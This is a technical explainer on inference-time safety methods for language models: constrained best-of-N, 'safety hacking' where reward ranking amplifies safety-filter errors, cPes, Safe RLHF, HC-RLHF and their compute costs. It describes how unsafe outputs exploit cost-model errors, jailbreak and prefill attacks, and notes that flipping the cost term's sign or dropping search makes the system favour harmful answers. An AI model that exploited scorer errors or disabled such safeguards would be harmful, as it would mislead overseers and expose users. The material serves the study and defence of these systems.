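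If the system filters drafts by cost and then ranks them by reward, pessimistic reward estimates don't correct errors in the filter, because a draft's reward doesn't affect whether it passes. To be pessimistic about harm, the system has to raise the estimated cost of doubtful drafts so that more of them fail. Constrained pessimistic sampling is an attempt to extend the chi-squared approach to this setting.

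## When unsafe responses pass the filter and win the ranking

Suppose again that the cost model underestimates the cost of the risky wasp-nest method, so that 22% of the drafts that pass the filter recommend it. A system that picked a passing draft at random would recommend the method 22% of the time, regardless of the number of drafts. Constrained best-of-N recommends it whenever at least one passing draft does, which happens 99% of the time with twenty drafts.

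Wachi and colleagues named this failure safety hacking and divided it into two parts. Contamination is the share of passing responses that are unsafe, which is 22% here. Amplification is the increase from ranking by reward, which raises the 22% to 99%.

The reward model scores the responses correctly in this example. The risky method works better on wasps, so a scorer that ignores harm should rate it higher. The overoptimization described in the last section requires a flawed reward model, but a single error in the cost model is enough to cause safety hacking.

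### Contamination varies with the prompt

A filter with fixed error rates, such as one that passes 98% of safe drafts and 2% of unsafe ones, can be reliable on one prompt and nearly useless on another.

| Safe share of all drafts | Drafts that pass | Unsafe share of passing drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 69% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 31% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 7% | 28% |
| 1% | 3% | 67% |

An attack that makes the language model write more unsafe drafts thus raises contamination, even if it doesn't affect the filter. Drawing more drafts doesn't help, because each new passing draft is as likely to be unsafe as the last. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, make this argument about computer programs that a system regenerates until they pass a set of tests. When they penalized wrong programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten,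 even with no penalty for computation. If the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the benefit of a right one, the best number could be zero.

A low pass rate is a warning that the responses that do pass may be unsafe. In mathematics, *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that human experts found more wrong solutions among those accepted when the model had needed many attempts to get one accepted. A system that keeps sampling until a response passes will answer more prompts with low pass rates, and this alone can raise its failure rate.

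Safety hacking is unlikely when N is small and unsafe drafts rarely pass the filter. An unsafe response can win only if at least one draft is both unsafe and passes the filter, so the chance of safety hacking is at most N times the probability of drawing such a draft. If that probability is 0.1%, ten drafts give a chance of at most 1%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves a similar result for random choice among accepted answers. An imperfect checker does almost as well as one that never accepts a wrong answer when there are few samples, but its errors limit the success rate when there are many.

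### How ranking changes the odds

Whether the limit of N times that probability is close to the truth depends on how the rewards compare. For any reward score t, let S(t) be the probability that a single draft passes the filter, is safe and scores above t. Let U(t) be the probability that it passes, is unsafe and scores above t. Wachi and colleagues prove that the chance of safety hacking with N independent drafts is at least

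(1 − S(t))^N − (1 − S(t) − U(t))^N

The first term is the chance that no safe passing draft scores above t. Subtracting the chance that no passing draft of either kind does leaves the cases in which only unsafe drafts score above t, and in those an unsafe draft must win. Swapping the roles of safe and unsafe drafts gives an upper bound:

1 − (1 − U(t))^N + (1 − U(t) − S(t))^N

Both bounds hold for every t, so one can choose whichever t makes each bound tightest.

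Suppose 1% of samples are unsafe responses that pass the filter and outscore every safe one. Setting t at the highest safe score makes S(t) zero and U(t) 0.01. The lower bound on the probability that an unsafe response wins is then 1 − 0.99^N, which is about 0.63 at N = 100 and 0.99 at N = 500.

The calculation is more complicated when some safe drafts also score above t. With S(t) = 0.001 and U(t) = 0.01, the lower bound falls from 57% at N = 100 to 37% at N = 1,000, because at least one of the 1,000 drafts is probably both safe and above t. A higher t might give a better bound. As N grows, the outcome depends on higher and higher scores, which only the best few responses of each kind reach.

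Suppose the threshold t can rise with N so that the expected number of safe passing drafts above it, N · S(t), approaches zero while the expected number of unsafe ones, N · U(t), grows without limit. The probability of safety hacking then approaches one as N grows. If the safe drafts have this advantage instead, the probability approaches zero by the upper bound. Failure can therefore be nearly certain when contamination is 0.01% and very unlikely when it is 20%.

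### Why average accuracy is not enough

Wachi and colleagues construct a case in which the reward and cost models are both almost perfect on average. The reference model can write only two responses, a safe one and an unsafe one, and it writes the unsafe one with probability ε. The filter admits the safe response and mistakenly admits the unsafe one too, and the reward model scores the unsafe one slightly too high. Constrained best-of-N returns the unsafe response whenever it appears among the N drafts, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N.

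With ε = 0.001, the filter classifies 99.9% of responses correctly. Its scores have a root-mean-square error of 0.03 if the pass mark is 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reward model's error is also about 0.03 if it overrates the unsafe response by one point. Yet the chance of safety hacking is 23% with 256 drafts and 95% with 3,000. Reducing ε brings both errors towards zero but only increases the number of drafts needed for failure, since about 3/ε drafts are always enough for a 95% chance.

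An accuracy test weights each response by how often the reference model generates it, so an error on one response in a thousand barely affects the result. But selection can make the system return that response almost every time. The size of the reward error hardly matters, because a response ranks first whether it leads by 0.001 points or by ten.

This is a worst case and doesn't show that accurate models usually fail. A more general result assumes that true rewards stay within a fixed range and that reward errors follow roughly a bell curve in their upper range, with a wider spread among admitted unsafe responses than among admitted safe ones. Under these assumptions, safety hacking becomes certain as N grows, even if the unsafe responses are much less helpful. The wider spread is plausible because an unsafe response odd enough to pass the filter may also be unlike the reward model's training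 data, but developers would have to check it.

### A toy experiment

In a simulation of this effect, 39% of drafts were safe and admitted, 1% were unsafe but admitted, and the filter correctly rejected the other 60%. The true rewards were 0.8 for the safe group and 0.2 for the admitted unsafe group. The learned reward was the true reward plus random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the safe group and 1.0 for the unsafe one.

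Among runs in which at least one draft passed the filter, constrained best-of-N returned an unsafe response 2.3% of the time at N = 1 and 99.96% of the time at N = 8,192. The average true reward fell from 0.786 to 0.200. At N = 8,192, about 3,200 safe drafts and only 82 unsafe ones pass, but the best safe draft typically scores about 1.5 and the best unsafe one about 2.6. Choosing at random among the passing drafts kept the unsafe rate near 2.3% as N grew.

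In the controls, the rate of safety hacking depended heavily on the noise. When Wachi and colleagues gave both groups noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the rate fell to zero by N = 32, so more drafts made the system safer. With 0.6 for the unsafe group, the rate was 0.697 at N = 8,192. The simulation confirms the mechanism described by the theorem, but its noise levels are invented, so it can't show how large the effect is in a real system.

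### The experiment with language models

Wachi and colleagues tested this using the 714 harmful requests mentioned earlier, with 256 responses to each from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the main test, the filter was Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier, and a response passed if the classifier gave it at least a 95% probability of being safe. The 7-billion-parameter Beaver reward model from the *Safe RLHF* project ranked the responses that passed. A separate 13-billion-parameter classifier from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, then judged whether each response was really unsafe.

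Among prompts that got an answer, the rate of safety hacking rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. The average Beaver reward also rose, but the answers got lower grades from GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model that judged whether they were both safe and useful. The increase in safety hacking is large enough to matter, but the rate stayed far below the near-certainty found in the simulation.

The researchers separately counted two ways an unsafe response can win. Either no safe draft passed the filter, or at least one did but an unsafe draft scored higher.

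| Selection | Total | No safe draft passed | Unsafe draft outscored a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0% |
| 256 drafts, Beaver reward | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| 256 drafts, Skywork reward | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

The parts don't sum exactly to the total because of rounding. With one draft, the system has no alternative to choose, so every failure belongs in the first category. More drafts usually include a safe alternative, and the first category shrinks to 1.6% at N = 256. In the remaining failures, the system had a safe response available but returned an unsafe one.

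As N grew, the unsafe rate of constrained best-of-N rose further above that of random choice from the same passing drafts. This is better evidence that the ranking favours unsafe responses than the growth of the last column, which could also happen if the system picked at random. If 9.1% of passing drafts were unsafe on every prompt, random choice would keep the total at 9.1%, but nearly all of it would move from the first category to the second as N grew.

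Wachi and colleagues repeated the test with the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma as the filter, setting its threshold so that about the same share of responses passed. Safety hacking rose from 12.1% to 14.8%. The standard errors are 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points, so this smaller rise could be partly chance. Both figures come from the same prompts, however, so a paired comparison would be more precise. When both safe and unsafe drafts passed the filter, an unsafe one had the top reward 35% of the time. The figures imply that this mix occurred for about 39% of answered prompts.

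### Swapping the reward model

For the Skywork row in the table, Wachi and colleagues replaced Beaver with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and kept the same drafts, filter decisions and HarmBench labels. Safety hacking now fell from 9.1% to 6.8% as N grew. Contamination was identical in the two runs, so the whole difference must come from the ranking. Among the responses that passed the filter, unsafe ones were more common at the highest Beaver scores, while safe ones reached further into the highest Skywork scores.

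A likely reason is how the two reward models were trained. Dai and colleagues trained Beaver's reward model on helpfulness rankings that ignored harm, so a detailed harmful answer could score above a refusal. Skywork's model learned from general preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 26 million curated comparisons and reports that this version picked the less harmful response 82.8% of the time on one benchmark and scored 96.7% on the safety part of another. Its single score seems to penalize some harm, so it can mark down harmful responses that the filter missed. The two reward models also differ in their underlying language models and amount of training data, so swapping one for the other can't isolate the cause.

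If this explanation is right, a drawback of separating reward from cost is that the reward model does not penalize harm in responses that get past the filter. A reward model that mixes helpfulness and safety would be better for ranking those responses, though it would be a poor choice for measuring the trade-off between the two.

The fall with Skywork may not hold more generally either, since it was observed on one set of prompts with at most 256 drafts. With more drafts, a rare unsafe response with a very high Skywork score could still rank first.

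### Constrained pessimistic sampling

A developer who can't be sure which way the ranking leans can limit how strongly the system follows it. Constrained pessimistic sampling, or cPes, applies the chi-squared method of Huang and colleagues to the responses that pass the filter:

1. Draw N drafts and discard those that fail the filter. If none passes, abstain.
2. Cut off rewards above a fixed maximum or below a fixed minimum.
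3. Give each remaining draft the weight max(0, (r − a) / β), choosing a so that the weights average one.
4. Pick a draft at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

The next table applies this to the wasp nest with the misjudged risky method. For cPes it gives the result with many drafts.

| Selection among passing responses | Refusal | Careful advice | Risky method | Average reward |
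|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33% | 44% | 22% | 2.8 |
| cPes, β = 10 | 27% | 45% | 27% | 3.0 |
| cPes, β = 2 | 4% | 49% | 47% | 3.9 |
| Constrained best-of-20 | 0% | 1% | 99% | 5.0 |

A larger β keeps the choice closer to random and gives up more reward. At β = 2 the system still recommends the risky method more than twice as often as random choice would, because cPes discounts high rewards without information about which passing responses are unsafe.

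The guarantee behind cPes applies to any policy q that returns only passing responses. Let p₊ be the reference model's distribution restricted to those responses, and measure how far q concentrates on some of them with the coverage coefficient

C = Σ q(y)² / p₊(y), summed over passing responses

C is 1 if q equals p₊ and grows as q bets on fewer responses. If κ is the contamination, meaning the unsafe share under p₊, Wachi and colleagues prove that

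chance of safety hacking ≤ κ + √((C − 1) · κ · (1 − κ))

For cPes, C is at most 1 plus the range of the cut-off rewards divided by β. This bound doesn't depend on N, so drawing more drafts can't push the failure rate past it. For constrained best-of-N, C can grow with N. When every draft passes and no two scores tie, C is about N/2, or 128 for 256 drafts.

With 2% contamination and a coverage coefficient of 2, the square root is √(1 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14, so up to about 16% of the returned responses can be unsafe, eight times the contamination. No better bound is possible from these two numbers alone, because a policy that makes every unsafe passing response eight times as likely, and every safe one proportionally less likely, has a coefficient of exactly 2. Reducing contamination to 0.1% lowers the bound only to about 3.3%, because of the square root.

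A developer usually doesn't know κ. It is at most

e² / (b² × pass rate)

where e is the root-mean-square error of the filter's score and b is the pass mark. With e = 0.1 and b = 0.95, contamination is at most 1.3% on a prompt where 83% of drafts pass, but the limit rises to 22% on one where only 5% do. Both e and the pass rate refer to a single prompt, so a filter's average error over a test set can't simply take their place.

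In the simulation, cPes with β = 1 kept safety hacking between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N, below the bound of 34%. With β = 0.02, the rate at 8,192 drafts was 15%, because a small β restores most of the preference for the top score. In the language-model experiment with Beaver, cPes was closer to random choice than constrained best-of-N was, in both safety hacking and reward.

With the Skywork reward model, the order reversed. At N = 256, cPes returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for constrained best-of-N. Skywork's ranking favoured safe responses, and cPes weakened that effect too. cPes therefore limits the harm from a bad reward model but also reduces the benefit of a good one. To find out which case applies, a developer could have people label some of the highest-scoring responses that pass the filter. If a larger share of these are unsafe than of all the drafts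 that pass, generating more drafts will probably increase the rate of unsafe responses.

### Beam search and adaptive search

The theorems require N independent drafts from a fixed reference model, a single pass through the filter and a single ranking. They do not cover InferenceGuard's beam search or any method that uses early scores to decide what to write next. Wachi and colleagues suspect that such methods amplify filter errors more, because they repeatedly steer generation towards high scores, but have no results on this.

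Research on mathematical reasoning gives some support. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) treats best-of-N as a beam search one step deep. A deeper search picks the highest of many noisy scores at every step, so it has more chances to choose an overrated candidate. A beam can also lose all its good options at once. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) bounds the probability that the beam fills up with prefixes that can't lead to a correct answer. For example, suppose a beam keeps four prefixes, and 60 bad prefixes each have an independent 10% chance of outscoring every good one. At least four will do so 86% of the time, leaving only bad prefixes in the beam, and a search that can't backtrack won't recover.

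*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found losses of this kind. Guided search began well ahead of repeated sampling, but in one set of tests repeated sampling overtook it at four samples and led by about 20% at 32 samples. But a wrong step in a proof differs from a harmful sentence, and nobody has yet measured how often a beam fills with unsafe prefixes whose harm the cost model underestimates.

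### Judges that err too

A response counts as safety hacking if Llama Guard passes it and HarmBench flags it, so the measured rates are strictly rates of disagreement between two classifiers. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) compared both classifiers with human labels on 100 responses, half of them harmful.

| Classifier | Harmful responses missed | Safe responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
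| HarmBench | 12% | 22% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion parameters | 50% | 10% |

If HarmBench had wrongly flagged 22% of safe responses in the experiment by Wachi and colleagues, the measured rate of unsafe responses at N = 1 would have been at least about 20%. It was 9.1%, so HarmBench must have flagged a smaller share of safe responses there, perhaps because many responses were plain refusals. False positives could still make up much of the 9.1%. HarmBench can also miss harmful responses, which would make the measured rate too low. When Eiras and colleagues had responses rewritten as stories, the share of harmful ones that HarmBench missed rose from 12% to 36%, although a human annotator's judgments did not change.

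Safety judges are less accurate on hard cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several judges with human labels on responses to attacks, and the judges did little better than chance. The audit included only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, so the result doesn't measure their accuracy on ordinary text. The paper also found that drawing many samples gives a judge more chances to raise a false alarm, which inflates the apparent success of attacks that rely on repeated sampling.

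The same thing could happen in a test of constrained best-of-N. The same HarmBench judge labeled the responses selected by both reward models, so random errors could not have made the rate rise with one and fall with the other. But if Beaver gives higher scores to long, detailed answers and HarmBench tends to flag such answers even when they are safe, the measured rate would rise with N without any increase in harm. GPT-5-mini's falling grades suggest that the answers did get worse, but it is also an automated judge, and its grades combine safety with usefulness. People could label the responses that each reward model selected at N = 1 and N = 256 to determine how much of the change from 9.1% to 13.4% reflects an increase in harm.

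## Safety and exploitability compared with trained constrained policies

Developers can fine-tune the language model under a cost limit instead of selecting among drafts. The resulting trained constrained policy writes one response per request and no longer needs the reward model or the cost model. But training, like selection, favours responses that those models overrate, so a trained policy can exploit their errors.

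### How Safe RLHF trains a policy

Dai and colleagues train on the combined score r − λc and adjust λ while the language model is changing. The process alternates between the weights and the multiplier:

1. The current policy answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the answers.
2. The program adjusts the policy's weights to make answers with a high r − λc more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model.
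3. The program compares the recent average cost with the limit d. It raises λ if the average is too high and lowers λ if there is room to spare.

To test whether adjusting the multiplier λ during training helped, Dai and colleagues also trained policies with seven fixed values of λ, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low values improved one goal at the expense of the other. Even the moderate values of 1 and 2 improved the model less than Safe RLHF did in GPT-4 evaluations. In the ideal case, fixing λ at the right value gives the same policy as the constraint. The difference must therefore arise because training stopped short of the optimum or because the seven tests missed the right value.

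The team ran the process three times. From the second round on, they attacked the current model (red-teaming) and added the successful attacks to the prompts. The model wrote three to six answers to each prompt, annotators labelled them, and the team trained new reward and cost models before fine-tuning again. The new labels cover the answers that the policy now gives, so they can correct reward and cost errors that the policy learned to exploit in the previous round. A developer could retrain the reward and cost models on the output of constrained decoding in the same way.

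Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful before training and 2.45% after the third round. Human comparisons also favoured the final model over the original, by margins equivalent to winning about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. Part of the test set came from the same red-teaming sessions as the training prompts, so the results are weaker evidence of safety against new kinds of attack.

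Other prompts gave much worse results. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports that a Safe RLHF model gave unsafe answers to 98 of 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, compared with 14 for the paper's own model. The paper graded the answers with its cost model, which may favour the model trained with it. Still, training safety into a policy's weights clearly does not make it immune to attack.

### HC-RLHF and SafeDPO

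Safe RLHF has no final check that the finished policy meets the limit on new prompts. Chittepu and colleagues added one in 2025 with High-Confidence RLHF (HC-RLHF). They set some prompts aside, train on the rest, and then run the finished model on the reserved prompts. The model passes if

average cost + t · s / √m ≤ d

where m is the number of reserved prompts, s is the standard deviation of the costs, and t depends on the confidence level. For 90% confidence and many prompts, t is about 1.28. With 4,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 5, the average must be at least 0.10 below the limit. If the model fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to an earlier model.

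To make a pass more likely, training uses a stricter constraint:

average cost + K · (standard deviation of the cost) ≤ d

The extra strictness is necessary because the program checks the same training prompts repeatedly, which makes the policy look safer than it is. The margin is four times the usual margin of error for a training batch plus twice the margin of error for the safety test. With a batch of 64 and a standard deviation of 5, the average cost has to be about 3.4 below the limit.

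The standard deviation term also has the side effect of penalizing answers far from the average cost in either direction, including very safe ones. In this example, an answer's total penalty starts to rise again once its cost falls to about 1.5 standard deviations below average.

Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, allowing a 10% chance of returning a model that breaks the limit. None did. Zero failures in 30 independent runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to 9.5%, so the result barely supports the 10% target. Every model passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would reject a model that breaks the limit.

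A 3-billion-parameter Llama model was also trained with Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF at five limits, with a single run at each. Both methods met the limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. HC-RLHF's built-in margin may explain the difference, and running Safe RLHF with a lower target would test that.

The guarantee covers average cost, as measured by the cost model, on prompts like those in the test. It doesn't depend on training, so a developer could run the same test on best-of-N with a fixed N and λ, treating the whole system as the policy.

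SafeDPO, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids reinforcement learning. It builds on direct preference optimization, a supervised method that fine-tunes a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but first changes the preference data to take safety into account.

### Two arguments about exploitability

Search is arguably less exploitable than a trained policy because best-of-N limits the effect of a scoring error. It chooses among responses sampled from the reference model, so it makes any response at most N times as likely. If one in a million of the reference model's responses is harmful but gets an excellent score, best-of-20 returns such a response at most once in 50,000 requests on average.

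Training does not cap divergence as tightly. The KL penalty limits the best policy's divergence from the reference model to at most the range of possible scores divided by β, since beyond that the reference model would have a higher penalized score. With a range of 10 and β = 0.1, the limit is 100 nats. A policy that always gives a response the reference model would give one time in a million diverges by only 13.8 nats.

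This argument applies to best-of-N but not to every kind of search. InferenceGuard selects several times per response and can ban likely tokens, so it can move much further from the reference model.

However, search uses the flawed scorers on every request, so an attacker can change which draft the system returns by writing a prompt that the cost model scores incorrectly. A trained policy doesn't use the cost model after training, so the attacker has to find a prompt that makes the policy itself produce a harmful response. Increasing N also gives search more chances to find drafts that exploit the scorers' errors, and an operator may increase it long after the safety tests, whereas a trained policy keeps the weights that its developers tested.

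Best-of-N can pick a draft because of a one-off scoring error. Training adjusts one set of weights across many prompts, so such errors should largely cancel out. However, a trained policy can learn a consistent error, such as a preference for long answers, and apply it across prompts.

### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning at equal KL

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) compared the two methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A 6-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgment, and smaller reward models learned from its labels. The team then optimized a language model against the small models and measured the "true" score from the large one. With D as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gain in true score:

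best-of-N: D · (a − bD)

reinforcement learning: D · (a′ − b′ log D)

The constants differ between the methods and depend on the size of the reward model. With both methods, the true score rises and then falls.

Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach either the same improvement or the same degree of overoptimization. A likely reason is that training changes the text in many ways that don't affect the score. So a policy that has moved ten times as far from the reference model hasn't necessarily exploited the reward model ten times as much.

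Best-of-N and reinforcement learning looked more alike when the researchers compared them at equal learned scores. Reinforcement learning initially had a larger gap between learned and true scores, but it later peaked at a higher true score. This weakens the argument that best-of-N is safer because it stays within a bounded distance of the base model. Best-of-N is safer mainly because developers rarely draw enough drafts to do serious damage, and stopping training early limits the damage similarly. Adding a KL penalty to training did not measurably improve the true score at a given divergence.

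These experiments had one score and no cost limit, so they don't show what happens when a policy exploits errors in the cost model.

### A cost-model error under training

In the wasp-nest example, suppose again that the cost model scores the risky method at −0.5 instead of +2, and that training finds the exact best policy for β = 1 and d = 0.

| Policy | Refusal | Careful advice | Risky method | Reckless method | True average cost |
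|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal training, correct costs | 11% | 56% | 30% | 3% | 0 |
| Ideal training, misjudged risky method | 3% | 21% | 66% | 10% | 1.65 |
| Constrained best-of-20, same error | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% | 2.0 |

When the cost model wrongly gives the risky method a low cost, the trained policy recommends that method more than twice as often. It also recommends the reckless method more often, even though the cost model scores that one correctly. The error lowers the average measured cost, so the multiplier needed to meet the limit falls from 0.65 to 0.34, which reduces the penalty for all harm. Constrained best-of-N never returns the reckless method, because the filter tests each draft separately.

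The falling multiplier results from limiting average cost, so a search that calibrates λ to such a limit has the same weakness. LARA sets λ once, using ordinary responses from the reference model, so a rare error has little effect on λ. In Safe RLHF, the error has more effect as the policy learns to exploit it, and λ can keep falling during training.

### Search and training on the same base model

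In the LARA experiments, Chittepu and colleagues compared search with Safe RLHF and SafeDPO, all starting from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Safe RLHF had the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, both in the separate reward and cost models' scores and in GPT-4o-mini's ratings. Calibrated best-of-20 was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless by the separate models' scores, but GPT-4o-mini rated the two about equal overall.

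The result for SafeDPO is tentative. SafeDPO's developers had not published their code, so Chittepu and colleagues wrote their own version with the settings from the original paper.

Safe RLHF's lead is harder to dismiss because two quite different kinds of judge agreed on it. But the comparison didn't control for the amount of optimization. Best-of-20 can diverge from the reference model by at most 2.05 nats, while Safe RLHF had no such limit. Safe RLHF may have led because it was optimized more, and a larger N might have narrowed the gap or made the best-of-N answers worse.

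The cost limits each method could meet also suggest that training lowers cost further than constrained decoding. With 20 drafts per prompt, LARA found no multiplier that brought this Llama model's average cost down to −5. In the HC-RLHF experiments, which used the same base model and preference data, Safe RLHF met a limit of −7 and HC-RLHF met −12. The cost models in the two papers may have different zero points, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. A very low measured cost could also mean that the policy had learned to exploit the cost model.

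### InferenceGuard and Safe RLHF

Ji and colleagues ran InferenceGuard on both Alpaca-7B and its Safe RLHF-trained version, Beaver-7B-v3, which allows a comparison of training alone, search alone and both together.

| System | Within budget | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, no search | 29.47% | 6.15 | 1.33 |
| Beaver, no search | 75.89% | 5.83 | −2.89 |
| Alpaca with InferenceGuard | 91.04% | 6.81 | −1.01 |
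| Beaver with InferenceGuard | 100% | 10.27 | −2.94 |

Search alone kept more responses within budget than training alone, but training alone had a much lower average cost. Each method did better on the measure it was designed for, so the table doesn't show that search is safer than training.

Beaver's training, the search and the grading also used cost models from the same project. If these models miss the same harms, every system in the table could look safer than it is.

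Based on human labels, the budget seems to measure more than harm. Beaver exceeded the budget on 24% of prompts, but Dai and colleagues' annotators found only 2.45% of its responses harmful. The two tests used different prompts, which could explain part of the gap. The budget may also penalize long answers, because costs are probably counted repeatedly.

None of these teams had people compare a search-guided reference model with a trained constrained policy, so it is still unclear which approach people would judge safer. On automated measures, Safe RLHF beat best-of-20 with a cost penalty, while a search that used much more compute met the budget guiding it better than Safe RLHF did.

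### Search on top of a trained policy

The last row of the InferenceGuard table has the best within-budget rate and reward. Search barely changed Beaver's average cost but raised its average reward from 5.83 to 10.27. Most of Beaver's drafts were already acceptable, so the search could choose among them by reward. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives a theoretical reason to combine search with safety training. Its bound on the loss from selection is smaller when the reference model is more likely to write the best responses, which should be true of a safety-trained model, according to the paper. Dai and colleagues also recommend checks before and after generation.

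The extra protection is smaller if training and filtering use the same cost model. In the wasp-nest example where the cost model misjudges a risky method, 22% of the reference model's drafts that pass the filter recommend that method. If the developer first trains the policy with the same faulty cost model, the share rises to 73%, because training makes drafts that wrongly pass the filter more common. A filter with a separately trained cost model might reject these drafts if it doesn't make the same mistake.

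### Switching the safeguard off

A search procedure is separate from the language model, so whoever runs the model can leave it out. Users can't remove the search if a company offers the model only through its own service, but if the company publishes the weights, anyone can sample directly from the reference model. Annotators found more than half of the responses from one such reference model, Alpaca-7B, harmful.

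A trained policy keeps its safety training when someone copies the weights, but further fine-tuning can undo it. Dai and colleagues warn that a bad actor could use their published data to train a model with the opposite goals. With search, reversing the goals requires no training, because adding the weighted cost to the reward when ranking drafts (r + λc), instead of subtracting it (r − λc), favours harmful answers.

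Changing the limit is also much easier with search. LARA needs only a new multiplier, whereas Chittepu and colleagues had to train a separate model for each limit in the HC-RLHF experiment.

This flexibility makes safety tests easier to invalidate. A test of a search system covers one combination of N, λ and d, and an operator can change any of them in a configuration file without repeating the test.

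## What search costs in computing, and when training is cheaper

A searched response takes far more computation than one from a trained constrained policy, and the operator pays for it on every request.

### The arithmetic behind one response

A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. Let G, R and C be the numbers of parameters in the reference model, the reward model and the cost model. Best-of-N with drafts of T tokens then takes about

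2 · T · N · (G + R + C)

operations, compared with 2 · T · G for a plain response. The ratio between them is N · (G + R + C) / G. With three 7-billion-parameter models and N = 128, search takes 128 × 3 = 384 times the arithmetic of one plain response.

Smaller scorers reduce the ratio a little, to about 165 with two 1-billion-parameter models. Running the cost model first also lets a program skip the reward model for drafts that fail. If 30% of drafts pass, the ratio with three 7-billion-parameter models is about 294. The main problem remains that the reference model has to write all N drafts. The formula leaves out the prompt, which each model can process once and reuse for every draft, so search needs relatively less extra computation when prompts are long and answers are short.

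Search also needs more memory. At two bytes per parameter, the three models take up 42 gigabytes, compared with 14 for a trained policy of the same size.

### Why the measured time grows more slowly

To write one token, a graphics processor (GPU) has to read all 14 gigabytes of the model's weights from memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore calls generation "memory-bound". If the program writes a batch of 128 drafts in parallel, each reading of the weights produces 128 tokens. Scoring is quicker still, because a scorer can process all the tokens of a finished draft at once.

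The running times Ji and colleagues report for InferenceGuard and competing methods show the effect. They used Nvidia V100 GPUs, which date from 2017, and limited responses to 128 tokens. "Budget" again means that the search used the tracked safety budget.

| Method | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-7B-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain response | 1.1 s | 1.2 s |
| Beam search, 128 beams, budget | 39 s | 39 s |
| Best-of-200, budget | 58 s | 58 s |
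| InferenceGuard without critic | 65 s | 39 s |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 71 s | 39 s |
| ARGS, reward only | 82 s | 94 s |
| Best-of-500, budget | 145 s | – |

According to the formula, best-of-500 takes 1,500 times the arithmetic of a plain response, but on Alpaca it took only about 132 times as long because the drafts were processed in batches. Best-of-N took 29 seconds with 100 drafts, 58 with 200 and 145 with 500, which is 0.29 seconds per draft each time. The batches were evidently full by 100 drafts, so adding more did not reduce the time per draft any further.

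InferenceGuard took longer on Alpaca than on Beaver, probably because it had to resample failed blocks far more often with Alpaca, which had no safety training. On Beaver, it took no longer than ordinary beam search. The critic saved no time on either model, although it has only a tenth as many parameters as either scorer.

These times come from a test that handles one prompt at a time. A busy service already fills its batches with requests from different users, so it has little idle capacity for extra drafts. Its compute per response will be closer to the formula's 384 than the times in the table suggest.

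Users also have to wait, because best-of-N can't show any text until it has finished and scored every draft. An operator can shorten the wait by spreading the drafts over more GPUs, but the total GPU time stays about the same. Lighter safety methods are much faster. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), which mixes the next-token predictions of two models, raised the time per response of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 3.3 to 16.9 seconds, about five times as long. In its tests, filtering with Llama Guard was in a similar range.

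### Why scoring prefixes costs more

ARGS generates only one response, yet it took longer than InferenceGuard. In these tests, it had to score 20 candidates for each token before it could continue.

Scoring a finished 128-token response once requires processing 128 tokens. Scoring 20 candidates at every position requires 2,560 scores, and if the scorer reprocesses the whole prefix each time, it processes about 165,000 tokens. Storing the scorer's intermediate results for the prefix (key-value caching) cuts this to 2,560 tokens, still 20 times as many as scoring the finished response once.

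Scoring in blocks takes less computation. With blocks of 32 tokens, a scorer that starts from the beginning each time reads texts of 32, 64, 96 and 128 tokens, or 320 in total. For 128 beams and two 7-billion-parameter scorers, the total is about 768 times the arithmetic of a plain response. Caching brings it back down to 384 times.

### Saffron-1

In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether tree search, which branches from partial responses, is worth this extra scoring when the goal is safety. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the reference model and the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 to score safety, with no reward model for helpfulness. They attacked the reference model by prefilling its answer with the first ten tokens of a harmful response, then let it write up to 32 more tokens.

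Tree search defended less well than best-of-N for the same amount of computation. At about 90 trillion operations per prompt, the attack succeeded roughly 50% of the time against best-of-N, 70% against a beam search and 80% against Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by sampling continuations. When the beam search considered four continuations of each prefix instead of two, attack success fell from 78% to 56%, but the search required 2.6 times as much computation.

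Qiu and colleagues blame the repeated calls to the scorer. Best-of-N calls it once per draft, but tree search calls it for every branch it explores, and even a scorer one-eighth the size of the language model takes a lot of computing when called that often. They add that tree search in mathematics often benefits from a majority vote among final answers, which isn't possible for open-ended safety questions.

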